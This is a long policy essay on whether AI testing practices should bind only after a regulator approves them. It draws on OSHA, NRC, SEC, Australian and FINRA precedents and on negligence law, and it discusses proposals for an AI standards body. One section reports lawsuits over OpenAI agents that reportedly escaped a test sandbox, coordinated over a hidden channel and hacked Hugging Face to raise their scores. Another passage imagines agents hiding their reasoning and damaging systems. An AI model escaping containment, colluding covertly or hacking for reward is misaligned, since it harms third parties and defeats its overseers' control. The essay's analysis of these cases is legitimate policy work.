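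When Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, it wanted the new Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to have rules to enforce from the start. Private bodies such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) had already written "national consensus standards" on workplace hazards. The Act required the Secretary of Labor to adopt every such standard within two years, unless he determined that it would not improve safety. According to *Kiewit Power Constructors* (2018), a decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' appeals, he could skip notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and considers objections.

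Before the act, according to EHS Today's *Seven Decades of Safety*, industry argued that federal standards were unnecessary because businesses already followed the consensus standards. If they did, adopting those standards would only give legal force to an existing practice.

OSHA used very little of its two years. The rules took effect in August 1971, about four months after the act did. According to *George Guenther Administration, 1971-1973*, an official Department of Labor history, adopting the standards verbatim and all at once gave OSHA a lasting reputation as a "nit picker". Large companies knew the standards but were not used to inspectors enforcing them as law. Most small businesses had no long-standing safety programme and little experience of federal regulation. In 1972 members of Congress introduced more than 80 bills to limit the agency's powers. Congress twice passed an exemption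 for small employers, which failed only because President Nixon vetoed the spending bills that contained it.

Many of the provisions had little to do with safety. Resources' *Workplace Hazards* gives examples such as open fronts on toilet seats and the height of fire extinguishers above the floor. In 1977 OSHA's new head, Eula Bingham, told inspectors to ignore violations that had no bearing on safety while her staff reviewed more than a thousand standards, according to the Department of Labor's *Eula Bingham Administration, 1977-1981*. OSHA issued the final rule, *General Industry* (1978), on 24 October 1978, seven years after the standards took effect. The rule revoked 928 provisions, about a tenth of the text of OSHA's standards, according to *The Labor Department in The Carter Administration* by Marshall (1981), who was Secretary of Labor at the time.

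OSHA also turned ANSI's recommendations into requirements, a problem it did not deal with until 1984. ANSI's standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. OSHA's *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) explains that the agency had treated both as duties and in some places had even changed "should" to "shall." For example, ANSI advised employers to put guardrails on certain platforms more than ten feet high, and OSHA's version required them.

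Employers challenged this and mostly won. In 1978 a federal appeals court held that the "should" provisions remained advisory because the standards body had reached "substantial agreement" that they were only recommendations. The court looked at what the people who made the rule had meant by it, as a canonist would. Another appeals court had already refused to enforce the rewritten guardrail rule.

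The worst consequence was a gap in the law. The act has a general duty clause, which requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards even where no specific standard exists. In 1980 the tribunal ruled that OSHA could not use this clause against a hazard that an advisory standard covered. An employer who ignored a recommendation about a serious danger was therefore safer from a citation than if OSHA had never adopted the recommendation. In February 1984 the agency revoked 153 advisory provisions, partly to regain use of the general duty clause. It kept 41 others that it had proposed to drop, because employers relied on them for guidance or because mandatory rules made no sense without them.

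A regulator that endorsed AI developers' safety frameworks as written would risk the same result, because the frameworks are full of words like "may" and "as appropriate". If Parliament gave developers a statutory duty to prevent harm, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has proposed, a company might answer a charge of negligence by pointing to a vague practice the regulator had endorsed.

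OSHA's rules were also much easier to adopt than to replace. The agency adopted the 1971 package without notice and comment, but it must follow the full procedure to write new rules. In 2015, the Center for Public Integrity found that OSHA had issued only 36 health standards and relied on mostly outdated exposure limits for the 470 substances it regulated.

### A nuclear guide from draft to endorsement

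The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, writes guidance on how to meet NRC requirements, and NRC staff can endorse all or part of it. The NRC's *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2012) recounts the history of one guide, NEI 12-06, almost step by step.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. That December, the American nuclear industry proposed a strategy called FLEX, which relied on portable equipment to keep a damaged plant's fuel cool. On 12 March 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare for a disaster that cut off power and normal cooling to every reactor on a site at once. Operators would first use installed equipment, then portable equipment stored on site, and finally supplies from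 elsewhere.

NEI submitted a draft guide on 4 May. The staff published a draft response on 31 May, listing its exceptions and clarifications, and gave the public thirty days to comment. Seven comments arrived. NEI rewrote the guide in July and again in early August, incorporating many of the staff's points each time. On 29 August, 117 days after the first draft, the staff endorsed the final version with some clarifications. The staff had also held twelve public meetings since the previous December.

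The endorsement made the guide "one acceptable approach" to obeying the order. An operator could use another method, which the staff would judge case by case. The duty came from the order, which bound operators whether or not they accepted NEI's guide. The EU's code of practice for AI works in much the same way.

The NRC kept checking the guide as NEI revised it. The NRC's *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2017) endorsed the fourth revision, but with detailed qualifications. NEI had proposed a way to check whether workers could carry out emergency tasks in time. The NRC accepted it as evidence that the tasks were feasible, but not as evidence that people would perform them reliably. NEI had also assumed that batteries would still supply some alternating current, whereas the order assumed that none would be available. The NRC staff accepted NEI's assumption only in combination with contingency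 plans for losing that supply. They required those plans for every kind of disaster, although NEI had described some of them only for earthquakes.

In August 2019 the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) turned the requirements of the post-Fukushima orders into a general rule. The commission still endorses industry guides in this way. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* (2026) reports that one such guide took effect in June, also with clarifications.

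Endorsement has not discouraged the nuclear industry from developing practices. NEI (2019) urged the commission to endorse another of NEI's own guides quickly, because this would give companies more certainty about licensing. Reactor operators are under a duty whether or not the commission endorses a guide, so an endorsed method adds little to their burden and helps them avoid an argument with the regulator.

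FLEX was not a custom, however, because NEI wrote it to influence and then satisfy an order. It did build on plans that nuclear plants already had for large fires and explosions. The industry's proposal came before the order, and the NRC acknowledges that public discussions moved the agency towards a more flexible approach than its own task force had recommended. That change may have been an improvement or a concession. The case is good evidence that careful endorsement is workable, but weaker evidence that the endorsed methods would prevent a meltdown, because no American plant has since had an accident on the scale of Fukushima.

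### Accounting practice with "authoritative support"

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had the power to set accounting rules for listed companies since the 1930s, but has left most of that work to accountants. In April 1938, it announced in Accounting Series Release No. 4 that it would presume a company's financial statements misleading if they followed principles without "substantial authoritative support", even if a footnote disclosed this.

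This resembles standing approval in canon law, except that the condition was the backing of professional opinion and not thirty years of use.

The weakness was that two contradictory practices could both have support. In 1962 Congress gave companies a tax credit worth up to 7% of the cost of new equipment. On a $1 million machine that would last ten years, a company could add the whole $70,000 to its profit in the first year or $7,000 in each of the ten. The accounting profession's board required companies to spread the benefit. The SEC announced in January 1963 that it would accept either method, and the board gave way the following year. Two similar companies could then report quite different profits.

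In December 1973 the SEC declared that the standards of the new Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, had substantial authoritative support and that practices contrary to them had none. The SEC was now approving an institution's future decisions instead of accountants' general practice, which made the rules clearer but left less room for custom.

The SEC kept control. In 1978 it declined to impose the board's method of accounting for oil and gas exploration, and the board suspended most of that standard. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, Congress replaced the board's voluntary contributions with a compulsory fee on listed companies. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, who had until then largely policed themselves, and made the new board's rules subject to the SEC's approval.

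### Online safety codes in Australia

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can make an industry's code binding on companies that had no part in writing it. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for eight sections of the online industry, covering material such as child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda. If the commissioner registers a code, she can enforce it across that section. eSafety (2023) put the fines for continuing breaches at almost 700,000 Australian dollars a day.

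The associations had been working on the codes since mid-2021 and resubmitted them on 31 March 2023, according to eSafety. Two months later the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, accepted five. She refused the codes for messaging, dating and gaming services and for a broad group of websites, apps and file storage services. eSafety (2023) explained that the code covering file storage failed to meet the statutory requirement to provide "appropriate community safeguards".

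Australia's eSafety Commissioner deferred a decision on the eighth code, for search engines, because it did not adequately account for the rapid arrival of generative AI in online search. eSafety's *Significant online safety milestone reached as Australia’s world-leading industry codes commence* reports that the industry redrafted the code and she registered it in September. If she had approved the first draft, the rule binding companies would already have been out of date.

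The refusals had consequences because the commissioner could write binding standards herself. According to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), she can do so once she has asked the industry for a code. She consulted the public, registered two standards in June 2024 and waited until Parliament's time to reject them had run out. According to eSafety's *New world-first standards set new rules*, the standards came into force on 22 December 2024 and also cover "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images.

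By then nearly nineteen months had passed since the refusals. A test for an AI model can become outdated in that time, so a regulator that refuses a testing practice might need an interim rule. The Australian codes are also weaker evidence for custom than they look. The commissioner asked for them, and companies wrote them knowing that she might impose something else, so the case differs greatly from approving a practice that had developed on its own.

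### Self-regulation on Wall Street

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit funded by member fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), it writes and enforces rules for American brokers, watches the markets for manipulation, and licenses securities professionals. Congress authorized such bodies in 1938. FINRA must file its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and generally has to approve them before they take effect. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself.

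Even when a regulator has approved a body's rules, the body may not act on a bad practice among its members. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares on the Nasdaq market. A dealer might offer to buy at $20 and sell at $20.25, but not at $20.125. A customer who bought and then sold 1,000 shares therefore paid $250 for the gap between the two prices instead of $125.

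The SEC concluded in 1996 that dealers had pressed one another to follow this convention and that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police it. The convention was widespread and frequent, and dealers treated it as an obligation to each other. It therefore met several of the canonists' conditions better than most AI testing practices do. It would have failed their reasonableness test because it harmed customers.

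Courts have also limited what a private regulator can do alone. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. A private AI body that could keep a company's model off the market would face a similar objection.

### Why some approvals worked better

The table compares how the regulators went about it.

| Case | Who wrote the rules | How the regulator reviewed them | Effect of approval | Result |
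|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, 1971 | Private standards bodies | Adopted them together within months | Duty for employers, though courts refused to enforce the advisory parts | 928 provisions revoked in 1978 and 153 more in 1984 |
| NRC, from 2012 | The industry's trade association | Section by section, with exceptions | An accepted way to meet an existing duty | Repeated revisions, still in use |
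| SEC, accounting | Accountants, then a named private board | General condition in 1938; named board in 1973 | Departures presumed misleading | Conflicting practices at first, clearer rules later |
| Australia, 2023 | Industry associations | Code by code | Duty for a whole section of the industry | Five accepted, one redrafted, two replaced |
| SEC, securities | A private regulator with member firms | Rule by rule, with public comment | Duty for members | Long-lasting, with serious lapses |

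A regulator needs enough staff and time to review industry practices, as well as the power to refuse them. The 1970 act let the Secretary of Labor leave out any standard that would not improve safety, so he could have left out the one on toilet seats. But OSHA was new, in a hurry, and responsible for five million workplaces. The NRC had nearly 4,000 employees and about a hundred reactors to supervise, so its staff had time to notice that a method for showing feasibility did not show reliability.

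Refusal also works better when the regulator can set a rule of its own instead. The Australian commissioner could write a standard, and the SEC could set accounting rules itself. The European Commission had a similar reserve power while the experts were drafting its AI code. The industry knows that a regulator without such a power may end up with no rule at all if it rejects an inadequate practice.

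Five cases can't establish much more than that. Four come from one country, and the helpful features tend to occur together. The NRC has expert staff, reviews documents individually and can shut a reactor down, so we can't tell from its record which of these matters most. Success is also defined generously, as rules that a regulator could enforce and revise, because nobody has compared accident rates with and without endorsement. An AI regulator would have few companies to supervise, which is encouraging, but the US government also has few expert officials to do it.

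### A FINRA for AI

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. The federal government would oversee the body, industry would provide most of its money, and its board would include independent technical experts. It would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier and would test those models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception. It would update its tests perhaps quarterly and eventually write some that developers could not see in advance.

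Under Demis Hassabis's proposal for a U.S.-led AI watchdog, developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to thirty days before release. Once the watchdog had shown that its assessment worked, frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he hoped to have it working by the end of the year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

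Kahn (2026) noted in *A FINRA for AI?*, a week after the proposal, that the idea had quickly gained support. By mid-September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment, according to a CNN report that Rubio-Licht (2026) cites in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The White House accord, which followed two weeks later, relies instead on auditors that each company hires for itself.

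Hassabis's sequence, with practice first and law later, is close to canon law's. It also avoids part of the chilling effect, because the eventual duty would cover every frontier model in the American market. But he doesn't specify who would decide when the assessment is ready to become compulsory. A developer that didn't want it to become compulsory could keep volunteering while arguing at each release that the tests weren't good enough yet. Congress could prevent this by naming the official who decides and setting a date for the decision.

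*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) accepts the FINRA model but argues that its details will determine whether it works. Its main concern is independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and AI developers that fund their own evaluators would have much the same relationship with them. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but even public members can acquire conflicts of interest.

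They would therefore separate three jobs. Only neutral funders would pay for defining what counts as "safe" and "tested". AI companies would fund shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research organisation with security expertise, could work with a civil-rights group.

This is stricter than the nuclear arrangement, in which the industry's own association writes the guide. The NRC can accept that because its staff can find the guide's faults. A government without such staff has more reason to insist on an author with no stake in the industry, so that requirement looks like a partial substitute for expertise the US government doesn't yet have.

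Nguyen and colleagues also want developers to commit money and access to their models together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. Such a commitment to Britain's AI Security Institute would have made Anthropic's September release harder to arrange. Nguyen and colleagues would train evaluators as a profession, with rules on conflicts of interest, and reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, since officials in London or Seoul will be reluctant to accept an American industry body's verdict.

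A body that tests AI models would face a secrecy problem that FINRA has never had in this form. A test might reveal a capability that is itself a national security secret, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which findings the body will publish, which it will share only with the developer and which it will classify. If officials wait until the first alarming result to decide, they will probably classify too much.

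*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes copying the PCAOB instead. Private auditors would examine developers, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards. This puts approval where the canonists would put it, and officials would review the audit standards without having to test each model themselves.

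Neither proposal can do much about how immature the tests are. Hassabis wants models to pass an assessment, whereas Nguyen and colleagues advise the body to certify a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring, because a test result for one model soon goes out of date. A process can last longer than a benchmark, but it is also easier to describe without committing the company to anything. Before certifying any process, the body would have to decide which steps are mandatory and which are only recommended. OSHA's "should" provisions led to years of litigation over that distinction.

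## How practice binds without a regulator's approval

Courts often give legal weight to industry practices that no official has endorsed. They do so mainly through negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. People must take reasonable care, and judges and juries often decide what was reasonable by looking at what others in the same business do.

A victim in such a case can argue that the defendant did less than its competitors, and the defendant can argue that it did as much as anyone. American courts find the victim's argument more persuasive. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. Following them is some evidence of care, but a defendant that did so can still lose.

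### The tugs without radios

The best-known case is *The T. J. Hooper*, a federal appeals court opinion (Hand, 1932) about two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York in March 1928. The tugs passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. By noon the next day they were in a gale off the New Jersey coast. The last barge in each tow leaked, its pumps failed, and it sank with its cargo after rescuers had taken off the crew.

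On 8 March, a government station at Arlington broadcast a forecast of strong easterly winds, according to LexPlug's *The Tj Hooper*. Four tugs on the same route as the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, the *Mars*, *Waltham*, *Menominee* and *A. L. Walker*, went into the breakwater that evening, partly because of the forecast. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working receivers, and nobody had posted storm warnings along the coast before they passed the breakwater.

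The trial judge held that the missing radios made the tugs unseaworthy. He thought that nearly all coastal tugs used radio and that the owner had therefore fallen below the custom of the trade. The appeals court upheld the result but found that only one line supplied its tugs with receivers, while the others left it to their crews. The owner could therefore say that it had done what most of its competitors did.

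The court rejected that excuse. It said that prudent conduct is usually common practice, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and courts must finally decide what care requires. A suitable receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it could save a tow.

The opinion describes a divided trade in which some tugs had receivers and some did not. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) instead follows the usual summary, citing the case as one in which going without a receiver was common practice. The court added that when some owners have thought a device necessary, it can at least say that they were right and the others too slack. The remark about a whole calling therefore went further than the case required.

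The narrower point is more useful for AI, where few practices are universal. For example, only seven of METR's twelve companies say they try to bring out a model's full capabilities. A canonist would ask whether seven is the greater part of the community, while a court following the *Hooper* could ask whether the seven are right, and might ask the same about a single company.

The same judge, Learned Hand, later put the comparison into algebra in a 1947 case about another barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by half a percentage point. The test prevents $5 million in losses on average, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If the same test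 on a much weaker model lowers that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, it prevents $1 million in losses on average, and the developer may skip it. The formula doesn't depend on how many competitors run the test, although their conduct is some evidence of what it costs and whether it works.

### Doctors and their own standard

Medicine has been the main exception. American courts traditionally let the profession's custom decide whether a doctor was negligent, so a patient had to show that the doctor had departed from it. Similarly, in the English case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor who follows a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of doctors is not negligent. The House of Lords added in 1997 that a court may reject such a practice if it has no logical basis.

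*Helling v. Carey* (1974) shows what courts risk both when they defer to a profession's standard and when they overrule it. Barbara Helling had seen her eye doctors for about nine years before they measured the pressure in her eyes and found glaucoma, which had already damaged her sight. She was 32, and eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington held the doctors negligent anyway, relying partly on the *Hooper*, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. The court said little about false alarms, which matter a great deal when doctors must test 25,000 people to find one case. The state's legislature passed a law the next year to restore the professional standard, but the courts read it narrowly. Other states have since moved away from deference with little controversy. By 2000, the legal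 scholar Philip Peters had counted about a dozen whose courts had expressly given it up.

Two reasons to defer to doctors' customs are that jurors cannot easily judge medical questions and that doctors owe a duty to their patients, so their habits should mostly serve patients. The first reason also applies to AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts can rely on industry standards and expert witnesses, but they warn that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies. The second reason fits AI poorly. A developer's tests protect people who have never dealt with it, and the developer bears the cost of the delay they cause. It therefore resembles the tug owner more than the doctor, and its customs deserve less deference.

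### What negligence could do with AI tests

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" through negligence law. Their example is the AI Risk Management Framework, published by NIST, the American standards agency. They are right if they mean that a court may consider the framework. But a company that ignores it breaks no rule, and nobody can sue until the company has harmed someone. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who are more cautious, wrote in 2024 that there was little if any case law on the liability of companies developing general-purpose models, and that courts had yet to say what care these companies owe.

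Lawsuits also have limits that no judge can fix. A victim must trace the harm to a particular developer's conduct, which is hard if a thief used an unidentified model to steal her bank password. Judgments can take years or decades, and most claims settle before a court can make any law. A company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a $20 million test would cut the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by one in ten thousand. The test saves $50 million on average, so a careful developer would run it. But a company worth $5 billion can lose only $5 billion, so the test saves its owners just $500,000, and they will not pay for it just to avoid a lawsuit.

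The most troubling limit is that when a developer tests for dangers, it creates records that a victim's lawyer can later use to show it knew of them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for AI liability, yet he calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that only they are well placed to find. He concludes that government institutions or neutral experts must be able to check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

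Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should do much more than fill gaps until regulation arrives. He has also argued for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Custom would then matter much less, since a company could not defend itself by showing that it ran every test its rivals run. Ramakrishnan would also reduce the role of custom, but by less. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime, he would let the victim's case go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

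### The suits over Hugging Face

Van der Merwe and colleagues illustrated careless development with an invented case in which researchers test a model's hacking ability and its computer worm escapes the test environment. Something similar happened two years later, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

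Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. According to its complaint, about 1,200 agents communicated over a hidden channel, and about 700 of them joined an attack to get data that would improve their scores. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST seeks only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

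LASST relies on California's anti-hacking statute and its Unfair Competition Law, so industry custom is not central to its case. Breaking into a computer would be unlawful even if every developer's agents did it. But what the industry knew could still matter, because the suit alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The more widely developers understood that agents could escape, the harder it is for one of them to claim it didn't know. California law also bars the company from arguing in its defence that the AI acted on its own.

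The state itself sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance (a harm to the community at large). It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

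The attorney general judges OpenAI partly by its public assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, and alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. A court that accepted this argument would hold OpenAI to its promises without first asking what its rivals do, much as California's law on safety frameworks holds developers to theirs. The complaint also refers to "adequate" safeguards, and to decide what is adequate, a court might well look at how other developers isolate and monitor their tests.

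According to Boone, OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The tug owner in *Hooper* could have said something similar. The reply may help the state, because OpenAI could hardly call the harm unforeseeable if every lab had identified the problem. It also doesn't show that OpenAI took the same precautions as other labs. Evidence that its test environment was as secure as its competitors' would be a stronger defense, but under *Hooper* a court could still find that all of them had been too lax.

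The complaint objects that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" protections while experimenting with its models. This should worry careful developers, because developers and Britain's AI Security Institute have good reason to test models that way. The better reading is that OpenAI was at fault for removing protections inside an environment that could not contain the agents. But no regulator has endorsed testing models with protections removed, so a developer accused of recklessness would have to persuade a court of the practice's value from scratch.

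### Terms that a trade takes for granted

Commercial law gives practice a more direct effect, because courts read a trade's usual practices into its contracts. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted for sales of goods, a usage of trade is a practice regular enough to justify expecting the parties to follow it. In 1932, the Supreme Court of Oregon considered a contract for horse-meat scraps containing at least 50% protein. Some of the scraps contained slightly less, and the buyer paid a lower price for them. The court let the seller try to prove that people in the trade treated 49.5% as 50%.

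A trade usage can bind traders even if no official has approved it and they don't think of it as law. It binds them because both sides presumably had it in mind when they signed the contract. They can therefore exclude it, and it applies only where no express term modifies it, according to a later decision excerpted by vLex.

Suppose a hospital group buys access to a frontier model, and the developer promises "pre-release safety testing in line with industry practice". If the developer had run no biological tests, the hospitals could point out that nearly all the developer's leading competitors run them. The hospitals would have a much weaker claim if the developer had run the tests using a cheap method, since developers don't share a common method. The developer's lawyers could also avoid the argument by leaving the phrase out of the contract. And Hugging Face would have gained nothing from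 any promise OpenAI made to its own customers.

### States without a superior

International law is the strongest example of custom that binds without approval from above. States have no common legislator, yet a general practice that they accept as law binds them. Custom can also form quickly. In 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the seabed off the American coast for the United States. Other states made similar claims, and a 1958 treaty recorded the basic right to these resources as one that coastal states already had.

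In the *North Sea* cases, the International Court of Justice said that a custom can form in a short period if practice is extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects. Applied to AI testing, this standard would give particular weight to the practice of the few companies that build the most capable models. The seabed rule began with a claim by the most powerful state in the world, which shows how much influence a leader can have.

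A state that keeps objecting while a custom forms can avoid being bound by it. In the *Fisheries* case (1951), Britain argued that a country could not close off a bay more than ten miles wide at its mouth. The court found no such general rule and said the rule could not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to the Norwegian coast.

For AI companies, this exception would have the strange result of favoring the least cooperative. A developer that had refused outside testing from the start, and said so at every release, would never have to accept it. Anthropic could not claim the exception, because it had cooperated with the British institute before September. The exception would also put start-ups at a disadvantage, because new states generally have to accept existing customs. By the same rule, a company founded in 2027 would have to allow outside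 tests that an older rival had escaped by objecting in 2024.

The exception makes sense for states because they are sovereign equals, and a rule that binds one of them without its consent needs some explanation. A company is not sovereign, and the legal system it exists under can bind it without its consent. A regulator may learn from a company's refusal how burdensome a practice is, but the refusal should not exempt the company.

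### Should only approved practices bind?

Even if a court's decision counts as approval, these examples don't support the proposal, which requires a regulator's approval before the practice binds. A defender of the canonical model can cite Austin's view that courts turn custom into law, and argue that the appeals court approved the use of radios on tugs when it decided the *Hooper*. This is a fair description of what judges do, but it doesn't fit international custom, which can bind states before any court has considered it.

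The best reason for requiring approval in advance is that it gives developers notice. They can read the regulator's decision and know the date from which a practice applies. The owner of the *Hooper*, by contrast, learned only in July 1932 what the law had required of it in March 1928. Four years is a long time in AI, where a widely used programming benchmark stopped being useful in eighteen months.

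A regulator can also check a practice before anyone relies on it, for instance by seeing whether a test catches dangers that researchers have planted. Courts check quality too, and the *Hooper* case is famous for it. But courts see a practice only after something has gone wrong, and jurors who know about a disaster will find it hard to judge how likely it looked beforehand.

Requiring approval before a practice binds also protects experiments. Developers still need to find out which tests work, and a company may hesitate to try an expensive one if a lawyer can later ask why it stopped. American evidence law addresses a related problem by generally barring a victim from using a precaution that a company added after an accident to prove that the company had been negligent. That rule doesn't help a company that tries a test, finds it useless and drops it.

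If the largest developers' habits automatically became law, those developers could set rules for their competitors by spending money. A company with billions in revenue can run a trial with human novices before every release, and a smaller one perhaps cannot. Hand's formula reduces this problem because it lets a court take account of the smaller company's lower risks, which a custom that bound everyone equally would not allow.

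These are good reasons not to let a practice create a duty by itself, but weaker reasons to ignore it. Suppose most developers avoid penalising a model's written reasoning, but no regulator has yet endorsed the practice. One company starts to penalise the reasoning because doing so makes its agents perform better. The agents then hide what they are doing and damage a customer's systems. If unendorsed practices had no legal effect, the company could argue in court that the regulator's delay had left it free to do as it liked.

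Approval could take a long time, as it did for Australia's online safety codes. If courts treated a list of endorsed AI tests as complete, the list could also shield companies from their general duty of care, much as OSHA's advisory standards once shielded employers.

A middle position avoids this. The regulator could enforce only endorsed practices before anyone is hurt, but a court deciding a claim for harm could still consider unendorsed ones.

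| What the developer does | If unendorsed practice has no legal effect | Under the middle position |
|---|---|---|
| Skips an unendorsed test, and no harm follows | No breach | No breach |
| Skips an unendorsed test, and harm follows | The victim cannot rely on the practice | The court weighs the practice as evidence |
| Skips an endorsed test, and no harm follows | The regulator can act | The regulator can act |
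| Runs every endorsed test, and harm follows | Depends on whether the statute grants immunity | Good evidence of care, but not a complete defence |

The last row follows van der Merwe and colleagues, who point out that complying with regulation is ordinarily evidence of reasonable care, not a safe harbour. They are wary of laws that would make it one. A company with guaranteed immunity has little reason to do more than the endorsed tests require, and safety practices could stop improving while the science is still young.

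Canon law similarly lets a settled way of applying a law guide its interpretation without a waiting period. The duty to take reasonable care is already law in most countries, so a court that asks what careful developers do is interpreting that duty and need not treat the practice as a new one. The canon law model therefore does not require courts to disregard unapproved practices. The claim that testing practices bind only after a regulator approves them is defensible if approval is needed for a practice to create a new duty, but not for it to serve as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

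The middle position gives companies less of the advance notice that made approval attractive. They would still have to guess which unendorsed tests a jury might expect. Because most claims settle, a practice could also put pressure on them without any court deciding whether it was reasonable. Some would also test less to leave fewer records. A legislature could reduce that incentive by adopting van der Merwe and colleagues' suggestion that the law treat investigating and documenting risks as evidence of care. It could also let developers drop an unendorsed test without penalty if they publish their reasons at the time.

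Under such a law, Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 would have breached no duty. If the model later harmed someone, the victim could ask why Anthropic had skipped a test that other developers accepted. Anthropic could answer that METR had tested the model. The victim would then have to prove both that the institute would probably have found the danger and that Anthropic would have acted on the finding, which few victims could do.

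## Where the comparison with the Church fails

Canon law's doctrine of custom requires a legislator above the community, but it doesn't require ranks within it. The comparison therefore holds even though the Church is a hierarchy and AI developers are not. A bishop can give orders to his priests, but parishioners who keep a fast are equals as far as custom is concerned, and none of them can order the rest to keep it. Similarly, OpenAI has no authority over Anthropic, but a state can make law for every firm in its territory and fine those that disobey.

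The simple form of the objection therefore fails. The objection is stronger when it rests on doubts about which state is the legislator, whether the companies are a community, and whether a regulator can do what a bishop does.

### Many legislators and no pope

The Church also has many legislators, since every diocesan bishop is one, but two rules limit conflicts between them. Under canon 13, people traveling outside their diocese are generally exempt from its local laws and must follow only some laws of the place they visit, such as those that protect public order. If two bishops still disagree, the pope can overrule either.

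A frontier developer offers the same model in dozens of countries on the same day, so it isn't like a traveller. No authority above the United States, the European Union, Britain and China can settle their disagreements.

Most conflicts between governments' rules would be mild. If the EU required an outside test and Japan did not, a company could run the test once and satisfy both. A conflict is serious when one government forbids what another demands. American officials might classify a finding that a model can break into military networks, while the EU expects the developer to report its test results to the AI Office. The White House's September request would have created another serious conflict if British law had required access. A company can usually avoid the conflict by withholding its model from one of the two markets, so the government with the larger market tends to get its way.

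The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the nearest thing to a common authority on testing. It has ten members, not including China. It began in 2024 as a network of "AI Safety Institutes" and took its present name after a meeting in San Diego, with Britain as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

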